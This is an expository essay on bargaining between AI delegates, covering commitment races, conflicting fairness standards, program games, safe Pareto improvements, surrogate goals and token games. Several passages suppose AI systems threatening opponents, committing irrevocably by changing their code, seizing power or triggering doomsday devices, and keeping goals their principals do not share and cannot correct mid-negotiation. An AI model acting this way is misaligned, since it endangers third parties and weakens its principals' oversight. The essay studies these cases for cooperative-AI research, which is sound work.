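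The danger is greater if the delegates interpret the same evidence differently. With costs of 15 each, no deal is possible if A's estimate of the government's chance of winning exceeds B's by more than 30 percentage points. To remedy conflict between humans and AI systems, Goldstein proposes better monitoring of AI capabilities and AI systems that analyse information as humans do. Two delegates could do the equivalent by agreeing beforehand on which tests count and how to interpret the results.

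Even then, B may run extra tests in private and show A only the favourable results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in secret. The sender does worse than if it could commit to showing everything, provided that the receiver is uncertain enough about how many more experiments the sender can run and that the sender could gain by selective disclosure after its ideal experiment. B may therefore gain by letting an outsider log every test. A joint test would also prevent selective reporting, but like inspecting the data centres, it could show A where to attack.

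## Why informed delegates may still make incompatible demands

Suppose now that A and B know everything about each other's costs, strength and preferences, that every commitment they make is binding, and that the capacity is divisible. None of the three standard explanations for a fight then applies. They may still fight, because neither knows which demand the other will lock in.

### A demand game

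Suppose A can demand 55 or 70 units, and B can demand 30 or 45. They choose at the same time and can't change their demands afterwards. If the demands add up to less than 100, the delegates split the remainder equally. If they add up to more, they fight.

| | B demands 30 | B demands 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 55 | 62.5, 37.5 | 55, 45 |
| A demands 70 | 70, 30 | 45, 25 (fight) |

Each delegate does best to demand a lot if the other demands little, and little if the other demands a lot. There are therefore two equilibria without randomising, 70/30 and 55/45. The government prefers the first and the company the second. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

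In a third equilibrium, both delegates randomise. A demands 70 with probability 0.6, so B expects 33 units from either of its own demands. B demands 45 with probability 3/7, so A expects about 59.3 from either of its own. They both make their high demands with probability 0.6 × 3/7, or about 26%, and then they fight. Compared with a 60/40 split, the government loses less than 1 unit on average and the company loses 7.

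The delegates risk a fight less often when it would do more damage. If each side lost 30 units in a fight instead of 15, A would demand 70 with probability 3/11 and B would demand 45 with probability 3/13. They would fight in only 6% of cases, and the average waste would fall from 7.7 units to 3.8, even though each fight would destroy twice as much.

The delegates could avoid the fight by tossing a coin in public to choose between 70/30 and 55/45, but they would have to agree on the odds. A fair coin gives the government 62.5 units on average and the company 37.5. A coin that selects 70/30 one time in three gives them 60 and 40. A would argue for the fair coin and B for the biased one.

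### Commitment races

If B learns that A has already committed to demanding 70, B will settle for 30, so each delegate wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates the danger with the game of chicken. The first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Committing first helps A only if B learns of A's commitment before making its own. If A locks in 70 an hour before B chooses, but B hasn't heard about it, A gains nothing by being earlier.

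Kokotajlo argues that the delegates would benefit as a group from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing early, when it knows less. A race to commit could therefore lead even a very capable AI system to make a risky commitment before it has understood the consequences.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, which is some reason for optimism. But an AI system might be able to irrevocably commit itself on a whim by changing its code, which a person can't do. Reputation may also restrain AI systems less, for example if they can make threats so severe that the victim gives in regardless of what others may conclude from it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but considers the stakes high enough to study them.

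Less reliable commitments wouldn't necessarily make the outcome easier to predict. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) studies two bargainers who name their demands at the same time. A stubborn bargainer can never back down, while a rational one can concede at any time. Neither knows which kind the other is, so this model brings back private information. If stubborn bargainers are rare, any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium. If nearly everyone is stubborn, the parties either agree at once or wait so long that the deal is worth almost nothing to them.

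### Different ideas of fairness

Delegates may also clash without trying to take advantage of each other. In the earlier example, the law forbids A to sign away more than 40 units. If A uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (65/35) and B uses the Nash solution (60/40), A demands 65 and B demands 40. The demands add up to 105, so the delegates fight, and their principals get 45 and 25.

Kokotajlo imagines a more dramatic version, in which two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

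Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, call this problem normative disagreement. They represent an idea of fairness by a welfare function, which scores an outcome by combining the parties' utilities. In one of their examples, two people want to go to a concert together:

| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
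| First chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky is better for whoever is worse off. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives the two people 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of their payoffs is then highest. All three standards are impartial, meaning that the best option under each would stay the same if the two people swapped places.

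If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin would satisfy every impartial standard. Impartial standards conflict in the two-delegate case because the parties' positions differ. Impartiality still rules out some outcomes. For instance, no impartial standard favours payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents on four simple games to see how much this matters. Two of the games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two, a repeated version of the concert game and a game in which players collect coins on a grid, had more than one. In the coin game, the players earned the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but this benefited one player more. The outcome was more equal if the other player sometimes took a coin alone.

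The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the two games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually still cooperated. In the other two, they did slightly worse if they had trained on the same welfare function and much worse if they had trained on different ones. In the coin game, some agents punished a partner that followed a different welfare function as if it were cheating.

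In the concert game, agents without an explicit welfare function also failed to coordinate in many cases when they came from different training runs, because the same learning algorithm settled on Bach in some runs and on Stravinsky in others. Two developers who use the same method may therefore still produce incompatible delegates.

People from different societies also seem to learn different standards. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) cites research in which Western university students usually offer between 42% and 48% on average, while the averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that pair people from different cultures find less cooperation, but Torges considers this weak evidence because distrust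 of strangers could also explain it.

### Flexible delegates

One remedy is to give a delegate a list of acceptable welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues built agents that start with one function and choose again at random from the list when they notice that their partner is following another, but still punish real cheating.

In the coin game, an agent that maximised the total scored 0.82 on average with a separately trained partner that did the same. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under one of the standards. The score fell to 0.12 with a partner that disliked inequality and was 0.69 with a flexible partner.

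But the other side can exploit a flexible delegate. Under the 40-unit limit, suppose B accepts both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, while A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky. They agree on 65/35. The company would have got 40 if B had insisted on Nash and A had accepted both, so each principal has a reason to shorten its delegate's list of acceptable solutions.

Two inflexible delegates must waste something, even if they avoid a fight. Suppose that both the Nash pair of policies (60/40) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky pair (65/35) are equilibria, and that A follows its part of the second while B follows its part of the first:

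1. A can't get more than 60. If it could, its Nash policy would not be the best reply to B's, and the Nash pair would not be an equilibrium.
2. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 35.
3. Together they get at most 95, so they lose at least 5 units.

Stastny and colleagues prove in general that a delegate can avoid the loss against every reasonable standard only by using a policy that others can exploit.

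The experiments used small neural networks, and the agents knew each other's payoffs but could not discuss which standard to follow. Delegates that can talk to each other and read each other's programs have more options.

### DiGiovanni's model

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) considers delegates with these abilities. Its model divides the interaction at the moment when each side knows which single program the other has committed to.

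Before that moment, each delegate can do three things:

- Commit to a program, or to some constraint on the program it will use.
- Open or close an information channel, such as a trusted server that shows whether the other side has made a commitment.
- Prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to commit.

The programs determine what each side demands and what it does if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the delegates divide the resource. If they lock in incompatible demands, they carry out their fallback policies. For instance, A's program might demand all 100 units if it can prove that B's program would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least 50.

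A delegate doesn't have to choose its whole program at once. The government could first hand the negotiation to a successor system trained to follow a particular decision theory, a set of principles for choosing under uncertainty. It could also write strong norms of impartiality into an AI system's published specification and let outsiders audit it. These partial commitments let the delegate wait to set its exact demand until it has learned more.

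A delegate can benefit from closing an information channel because a commitment influences only those who know about it. Suppose delegate A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to delegate B that it will. Meanwhile, B might lock in a high demand, hoping A will adjust to it. If A visibly stops listening, B has less to gain from locking in that demand. But B may stop listening for the same reason, and then both choose without knowing what the other has done.

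Program equilibrium models usually assume that the parties choose their programs simultaneously and have fixed abilities. DiGiovanni drops both assumptions and doesn't assume that the programs form an equilibrium. The model still assumes that commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information, and that only two parties interact at a time, so it doesn't explicitly include the value of a reputation with others.

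### Three ways to avoid a clash

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni examines three ways one delegate might prevent a fight by adapting to the other, and argues that none is guaranteed to work.

B could look at A's program before choosing its own. But A can anticipate this and add a clause that demands 70 from anyone who has looked and 55 from anyone who hasn't. The clause makes sense for A because a delegate that looks probably intends to adapt, and so will probably accept 30. (If A can't write such a clause, it could monitor the server and lock in 70 as soon as B looks.)

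If B expects the clause, looking gets the company 30 units. B can get at least that much by demanding 30 without looking. If B thinks there is more than a 40% chance that A will demand only 55 from a delegate that hasn't looked, B does better by locking in a demand for 45, but they fight if A then demands 70.

B could instead choose a program that demands 45 but drops to 30 if the demands would clash. A can respond with a program that demands 70 whenever it detects this feature. The company again gets 30, so B may prefer a program that never yields. (Some programs react to a clash in a way that doesn't reward a higher demand. The next section describes them.)

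The third possibility is that the delegates reason so similarly that each can infer the other's choice from its own. If A and B both concluded that 60/40 was fair, and each took its own conclusion as strong evidence of the other's, they could coordinate without observing anything.

Two delegates with the same decision theory may still make incompatible demands. They may model the negotiation differently, notice different evidence about each other, take different shortcuts in their calculations, or have different evidence when they choose.

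DiGiovanni argues that capable delegates can't simply rule out a clash, without claiming that one is inevitable or that it is rational to risk one. The argument also depends on how detailed the delegates' commitments can be. If A could neither detect whether B had looked nor recognise a program that yields, B would have less to lose by adapting.

### Beliefs instead of equilibrium

DiGiovanni thinks we shouldn't expect the delegates to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each program is the best reply to the other. There are many possible conditional programs, so each delegate will be uncertain about which one the other has chosen. Resolving that uncertainty can also leave a delegate worse off, since looking at the other's program may lead the other to demand more. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for Nash equilibrium that takes this into account.

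The alternative is to ask what each delegate believes about the other, and what it would do given those beliefs. In the demand game, A demands 70 if it thinks the probability that B will demand 45 is below 3/7, or about 43%. B demands 45 if it thinks the probability that A will demand 70 is below 60%. The result depends on both beliefs:

| | B's probability that A demands 70 is above 60% | B's probability that A demands 70 is below 60% |
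|---|---|---|
| A's probability that B demands 45 is above 43% | 62.5, 37.5 | 55, 45 |
| A's probability that B demands 45 is below 43% | 70, 30 | 45, 25 (fight) |

For example, suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will make a high demand, and B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will. Given these beliefs, each does best by making a high demand, so they are certain to fight. Both have underestimated the chance that the other would make a high demand. In the equilibria of the same game, they fight either never or 26% of the time, depending on the equilibrium.

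One objection is that capable delegates will learn to predict each other. Some formal results support this, including Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's 1993 theorem that rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. DiGiovanni replies that what matters is how well the delegates can predict each other in this particular negotiation. B's past decisions depended on what B believed about others at the time, and those beliefs have probably changed. The stakes may also have been much lower then, or a court may have been available. It isn't clear how A should extrapolate from B's record.

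A rational delegate can predict other rational delegates by asking what it would do in their place, but only if there is a single rational choice. The economist David Pearce pointed out in 1984 that game theorists had often assumed this without deriving it from the players' rationality. DiGiovanni expects that there will be several groups of rational agents, and that similarity will allow accurate predictions only within a group.

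A Bayesian equilibrium doesn't solve the problem either. It allows A to be uncertain about B's costs, but A already knows those in the demand game. A is uncertain about B's strategy, which a Bayesian equilibrium assumes A knows.

DiGiovanni's criticism is strongest for a single high-stakes negotiation with little precedent. When the same delegates divide similar things thousands of times on a marketplace, they have much better evidence about each other, so equilibrium is a more reasonable prediction. Assuming equilibrium also limits what a modeller can claim. If the modeller can choose the delegates' beliefs freely, the demand game can produce any of its four outcomes, so a belief-based model needs independent evidence for those beliefs. DiGiovanni suggests looking at which demands stand out as natural and which beliefs training or competition would favour, but acknowledges that this is hard.

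It also helps to replace vague motives with expected consequences. Knowing that B doesn't want to be exploited isn't enough to predict whether B will lock in 45. A modeller should specify how likely B thinks A is to demand 70, and what B expects to get from each reply. Otherwise, the modeller might conclude that B, to avoid moving second, will ignore every offer from A, even those that could only help the company.

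### Can the problem be left to the delegates?

Capable delegates may well avoid most fights. DiGiovanni's earlier essay, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), says that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Aggressive demands are generally riskier than fair ones, because fewer opponents accept them. But the essay disputes the claim that intelligence makes conflict so unlikely that nobody needs to work on it.

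A common proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair demands more often the more unfair they are. Suppose B considers a 60/40 split in A's favor fair, A demands 70, and A would get 45 from a fight. If B accepts with a probability just below 0.6 and otherwise fights, A expects slightly less than 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60, so A gains nothing by asking for more than 60.

The policy also reduces the damage from an honest disagreement. If A demands 65 because it uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B can accept with a probability just below 0.75 and still leave A no better off than if it had demanded 60. They then fight about a quarter of the time instead of every time.

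DiGiovanni objects that this fully solves the problem only if nearly all capable delegates adopt the same policy, or if the other side chooses its demand in response to that policy. A might do neither. If A expects most opponents to give in to an unconditional demand, it may commit to demanding 70 without finding out B's policy, and B then fights 40% of the time.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues for leaving the matter to superintelligent systems. It argues that a delegate need not hurry, because it can think for as long as it likes before looking at the other's commitment. If both commit to about half without seeing the other's commitment, and to penalties that grow with the overlap between their demands, a small mistake does little harm. With the post's penalties, two sides that each demand 51% of a pie get 47% each.

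The author later found a possibly fatal flaw. B could add an exception and give in to a rigid demand if A made it without knowing that B would give in. The exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged A, and it gets the company 30 units instead of 25. But if enough delegates reason like this, the best strategy is to lock in a high demand without learning how the other side would respond, so delegates again race to do that.

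Torges argues that developers shouldn't count on the delegates to avoid making incompatible demands. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Torges thinks that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have avoided it, because greater intelligence doesn't determine which of several acceptable deals to choose.

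Training may fix a delegate's idea of fairness before anyone notices that it conflicts with another's. Even if A and B can still change their standards, they have to agree on a common one. Under the 40-unit limit, the government gains 5 units if they choose Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the company gains 5 if they choose Nash. They would need a rule for choosing between standards, but each possible rule would also favour one side. Torges says advanced systems might reason their way to a standard they both accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that do this.

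Developers have an advantage in choosing a standard because they know less about who will benefit from it. Suppose the government and the company choose one before they know what the law will say. The law is equally likely to forbid A to sign away more than 40 units or to forbid B to sign away more than 60. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives 65/35 under the first law and 55/45 under the second, while Nash gives 60/40 under both. On average, each principal therefore gets the same share under either standard, and both are better off if their delegates use the same one. Once they have agreed, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs little enforcement.

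Real developers will usually have some idea of which standard suits them, so they may face a milder version of the same problem. Torges expects agreement to be most likely when one developer is clearly ahead, because the other can see what the leader has chosen and adapt. In a close race, both may fix their choices before either learns what the other has chosen. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for its preferred standard, hoping the other will give way. Requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones would make later developers adapt to the first, but it would also give each developer a reason to release first.

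## Reducing the damage when demands clash

If A demands 70 units and B demands 45, they fight and lose 30 of the 100 units. The remedies so far try to prevent such demands. Another approach leaves the demands alone and makes a clash less harmful. For example, the delegates could settle a clash with the simulator described earlier, which gives the government 60 units on average and the company 40. In its 2026 research agenda on this approach, the Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat in place of a battle as a historical precedent.

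A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that makes none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained, and makes at least one better off in some cases. Formally, let *p* be the programs the parties would have used to bargain, and *f*(*p*) the changed programs. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if every party gets at least as much from *f*(*p*) as from *p* for every *p*, and some party gets more for at least one *p*.

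The parties don't have to agree on what is fair or what would happen without the change. Suppose A is sure that B will back down and expects 70, while B is sure that A will back down and expects 45. These add up to 115, so no split of 100 units would satisfy both, but both can accept the simulator. It makes no difference to a delegate whose prediction is right, and if both are wrong, it prevents a fight.

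This works only if the demands stay the same. Suppose the delegates choose their demands knowing that a clash will give A 60 and B 40. A then does better to demand 70 whatever B does (70 instead of 62.5, or 60 instead of 55), and B does better to demand 45 whatever A does (45 instead of 37.5, or 40 instead of 30). They will always clash, and the simulator is no longer a safe improvement, because a government that would have got 70 before now gets 60. The difficulty is to reduce the damage from clashes while the delegates keep bargaining as if clashes still did the full damage.

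### The original model

The idea comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. The payoffs are (Aliceland's first):

| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
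|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do and don't want to guess the probabilities. They can still improve on the default by giving both commissions two instructions: don't raise an army, and treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, worth −3 to each side. The argument that this is safe has four steps:

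1. An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the other side does. Having no army is strictly dominated here. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose such actions, and that removing them doesn't affect the commissions' other choices. By default, then, both countries raise an army.
2. They also assume that the commissions play two games in the same way if the games have the same structure. This means that one can pair up the actions so that each party's utilities in one game equal its utilities in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.
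3. The game in the new instructions has the same structure as the original game between two armed countries. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now both demand the desert without an army. If Bobbesia would have given way, it still does.
4. The clash of unarmed demands really gives each country 1 instead of −3, and the other three results are the same as before.

Each commission follows the new instructions only if the other parliament has given matching ones. Otherwise it raises an army and demands the desert, so neither parliament gains by cheating. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this method turns any safe Pareto improvement into a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each party at least what it could secure on its own.

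Sometimes one party can make the change by itself. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource. The first robot steals from it by default, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can commit it to stop stealing but still choose between projects as if it stole. The second robot then has no reason to restrict access, and both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose.

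Both assumptions about the delegates are open to doubt. The assumption about dominated actions becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments of their own or will meet again. The assumption about structure leaves out names and context, which often help people coordinate. Delegates trained on human text may also respond to names and context, and so may bargain differently over an army than over a harmless substitute.

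### Surrogate goals

The instruction to treat an unarmed clash as a war is similar to a surrogate goal, which is something the delegate cares about but the principal does not. A surrogate goal is meant to give the other side something harmless to threaten.

A can threaten to fight more destructively, which would make the government lose an extra 5 units and the company an extra 15. Suppose the company creates a worthless file that A can delete at a loss of 4.9 units to the government, and trains B to mind the deletion exactly as much as losing 15 units. A now prefers to threaten the file, because that puts the same pressure on B and the government would lose slightly less if A carried out the threat.

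| | Deal | Result if the talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens a destructive fight | 65, 35 | 40, 10 |
| A threatens to delete the file | 65.05, 34.95 | 40.1, 25 |

The company gives up 0.05 units in the deal and avoids losing an extra 15 if the talks fail. The ordinary fight still happens if they fail, because the surrogate goal deflects only the additional threat.

B must give in to threats against the file as readily as to threats against the company. A would return to the destructive fight if B gave in less readily, and would get better terms at the company's expense if B gave in more readily. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this balance concession equivalence, and notes that it doesn't require a broad change in the delegate's preferences. The target can also make surrogate threats a little cheaper than real ones, as in the example, to compensate the other side for the risk that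 the target won't give in as promised.

A delegate with a surrogate goal has a goal its principal doesn't share. Like a delegate with an artificially high minimum, it is useful only if the other side believes the principal won't correct it during the talks.

### Programs that renegotiate

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand and adds a clause for what to do after a clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe how it works:

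1. The program checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original instructions.
2. If so, it works out what the two sets of original instructions would lead to.
3. If both sides could do better than this, each program proposes an improvement.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise, they act on the original instructions.

In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it is refused. The demands add up to 130%, so they can't both be met, and the second system sets off the device.

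With renegotiation programs, the demands are still 50% and 80%. But each program also proposes that, if the demands clash, both sides try to seize power without using doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, both sides do this, without having to agree on whether 50% or 80% is the fairer demand. The result is still a conflict, and perhaps a terrible one, but both sides prefer it to one in which the devices are used.

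### Token games

The other side can rely on a surrogate goal only if it knows what the delegate really cares about, which is hard to check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) look for commitments that outsiders can verify afterwards from the parties' actions. A court could enforce such a commitment, or a party that broke it could lose its reputation. In one of their methods, a token game, the parties announce moves that mean nothing in themselves. A contract they have already signed specifies what they must do after each combination of announcements.

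Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments to this method. They illustrate it with a version of chicken in which the second player can also concede:

| | Second dares | Second swerves | Second concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better. This is a waste, since conceding produces the highest total. The players therefore sign a contract that creates this token game:

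| | Second announces "dare" | Second announces "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| First announces "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| First announces "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

The contract produces these payoffs as follows:

- After "dare" and "swerve", the first player dares, the second concedes, and the first pays the second 3. They get 8 − 3 = 5 and 0 + 3 = 3.
- After "swerve" and "dare", they do the same, but the first player pays 5.
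- After two announcements of "swerve", the first player pays 4.
- After two announcements of "dare", they use a lottery. With probability 5/12 both really dare, and otherwise both swerve. Each gets 5/12 × (−9) + 7/12 × 3 = −2 on average.

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The two games therefore have the same structure once conceding is ruled out, so the players should announce "dare" whenever they would have dared in the original game. Neither player is worse off than in the original game, and at least one is better off, whatever they would have done there.

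Although the contract is meant to prevent crashes, it keeps a 5/12 chance of one because some of the damage has to remain for the game to keep its structure. If the players agreed always to swerve after two announcements of "dare", announcing "dare" would become less risky, and they would have a reason to do it more often.

Token games don't always need payments. In an example from the 2025 paper, two countries dispute part of a seaway opened up by melting ice. If one backs down, it gets 0 and the other, the winner, gets 5. Control of the whole seaway is worth 8 to the country that has it and −1 to the other. A contract could give the whole seaway to the winner with probability 2/3 and to the loser with probability 1/3. On average, the winner would still get 5, and the loser would get 2 instead of 0.

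### When the parties can find an improvement

An outcome that already produces the highest possible total can't become better for one party without becoming worse for another, so a safe improvement has to leave it alone. Each party's new payoffs must also equal its old ones multiplied by a positive number plus a constant. If such a formula leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves all of them unchanged. From these facts, the 2026 paper derives exactly when a token game with payments can help. Leaving aside strictly dominated actions, one of two conditions must hold:

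- No outcome of the game reaches the highest total that is possible when dominated actions are included.
- Some outcomes reach it, but at least one party gets the same payoff in all of them. This payoff must be that party's best or worst in the game, and the party must have at least one other possible payoff.

The version of chicken above meets the first condition, since its highest total without conceding is 6 and conceding produces 8.

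Neither condition holds in the demand game between A and B. In three of the four outcomes, the parties share all 100 units and the government gets 55, 62.5 or 70. Any formula that keeps these figures the same must also keep the 45 that the government gets from a clash. The same is true of the company's payoffs, so no token game with payments helps. But if some joint arrangement that neither delegate would choose by itself raised the total to 110, a contract could add 5 units to each party's payoff in every outcome, including the clash.

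Committing to destroy value doesn't help in the demand game either. Such a commitment can make new improvements possible, even though it only lowers payoffs, because it helps a contract reproduce the structure of the original game. With two parties, however, this works only if at most one outcome is Pareto-optimal, and the demand game has three.

But A and B can still benefit if they involve an outsider:

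1. Before choosing their demands, the delegates agree not to fight. They sell an outsider a security that pays 30 units if their demands clash and nothing otherwise.
2. They split the price equally and then announce their demands.
3. If the demands are compatible, they divide the capacity as usual.
4. If the demands clash, A gets 45 units, B gets 25, and the outsider gets the 30 that the fight would have destroyed.

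In the equilibrium where both delegates randomise, their demands clash with probability 0.6 × 3/7, so the security is worth 30 × 0.6 × 3/7, or about 7.7 units. If the outsider pays that much, each side gets about 3.9 units more, whatever it demands. The government's average rises from 59.3 to 63.1 and the company's from 33 to 36.9, for a total of the full 100. If the delegates chose their demands with the simulator in mind, they would always clash. The price of the security doesn't depend on what the delegates demand, so it gives them no reason to change their demands.

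Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that almost any game allows an improvement of this kind if the buyer thinks a wasteful outcome is possible. The exceptions are games in which every outcome that might happen already produces the highest total. But the result needs three safeguards. The delegates must not commit to any demands before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no way to influence the talks, because it profits from a clash. And the price must stay secret until the end, in case the delegates could learn something about each other from it.

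A marketplace could probably meet these conditions. If nobody wanted to buy the securities, two pairs of delegates with separate disputes could exchange theirs, so that each pair received what the other would have wasted. If a security pays out when two governments clash, I find it harder to imagine a buyer who has no influence over either of them.

To see how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three actions per player to nine. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The table shows the percentage of games in which a safe Pareto improvement existed:

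| Method | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| Giving the delegates different utilities | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 46.3% |

The commitment to destroy value raised the figure for token games without payments from 9.0% to 10.6%. The 46.3% is less impressive than it looks, because in 71% of those games only one of the two players could gain. It is also a poor guide to disputes over a fixed amount. When two parties divide 100 units, many outcomes have exactly the same total, which practically never happens with random payoffs. These ties are why token games with payments fail in the demand game.

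### Will the parties demand more?

People with insurance may take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. Delegates that expect a clash to be cheap may likewise demand more.

Suppose A and B agree that after a clash the government will get 55 units, the company will get 30, and 15 will lie idle. Both prefer this to a fight. But depending on B's demand, A now gets either 70 or 55 by demanding 70, and either 62.5 or 55 by demanding 55, so it loses nothing by making the high demand. The same is true of B. If both demand more as a result, they always end up with 55 and 30, which is worse for both than the 59.3 and 33 they averaged when a clash meant a fight and both delegates randomised.

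B should therefore agree to such an arrangement only if it won't lead A to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to make this precise:

- Participation independence: A demands the same as it would have if B had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: A demands the same as it would have if, before choosing its demand, it had known that B would not take part.

A party can meet participation independence without meeting the second condition. Suppose the government meets it by writing a program that demands 70 from everyone, whether or not they renegotiate. The government may have chosen 70 only because it expected B to renegotiate, and would otherwise have chosen 55. If B does not renegotiate and demands 45, the result is a real fight that the government's expectations helped to cause.

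Participation independence is easier to check than foreknowledge independence. If B can read A's program, B can see how A would have treated a version of B that doesn't renegotiate. To check foreknowledge independence, B would have to know what the government would have written if it had believed something else. The agenda leaves open whether parties need to insist on foreknowledge independence.

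### Choosing between improvements

Many safe improvements may be available, and the parties can disagree about which to use, just as they disagreed about the original division. A might accept only the simulator, which gives the government 60 on average, while B accepts only a fair coin, which gives the company 50. If neither accepts the other's choice, they still fight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make this problem harder, because the parties can use them to shift gains from one to the other.

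DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their example, two AI assistants have to choose a time for a meeting:

| | Second chooses slot 1 | Second chooses slot 2 | Second chooses slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First chooses slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two assistants scheduling a meeting may each insist on their own principal's favourite slot because they expect the other to give in, and so fail to agree on a time. To avoid this, each assistant can name a set of outcomes that it would accept after a clash. If the sets overlap, the assistants choose an outcome from the overlap where neither party could do better without the other doing worse.

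The sets should at least include the Pareto meet minimum, the outcome in which each party gets the lowest payoff it receives in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Here that is 1 for each party, which they get by meeting in slot 3. The first assistant can safely accept this outcome because it gives the second only 1, no more than the second would get by giving in. The second therefore gains nothing by provoking a clash. Each program may need to adjust its set to the other's, so that it doesn't settle for slot 3 when the other side would have accepted something better.

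DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party finds a program that accepts such outcomes at least as good as one that doesn't. If both parties use these programs, each gets at least its minimum. They don't have to reach a Nash equilibrium or predict each other correctly. But the theorem does make several assumptions:

- Each side knows all the payoffs and can read exactly how the other's program would respond to any program.
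- The parties commit independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for using a program that renegotiates.
- Each is also certain that the other won't become less accommodating because it has added these safe outcomes to its set.
- A party that is indifferent between accepting more outcomes and accepting fewer chooses to accept more.

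The assumptions about punishment are the most doubtful. The argument for them is that a party would have no reason to bargain harder against a renegotiating program, because it could lose the better fallback by doing so. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that B might look only at whether A renegotiates at all, and treat every delegate that does as an easy target. It also found that the published program offers its fallback too freely, which could invite tougher bargaining. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this. The agenda also cites unpublished work suggesting that the parties may not have to commit independently, but says both results need checking.

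The value of the guarantee depends on which deals are possible. In the demand game with four outcomes, the guarantee is worth 55 to the government and 30 to the company, compared with 45 and 25 from a fight. But if the delegates can divide the 100 units in any way, the Pareto-optimal outcomes include giving everything to either side. The guarantee then falls to 0 for each side, which makes it useless because both can expect more from a fight.

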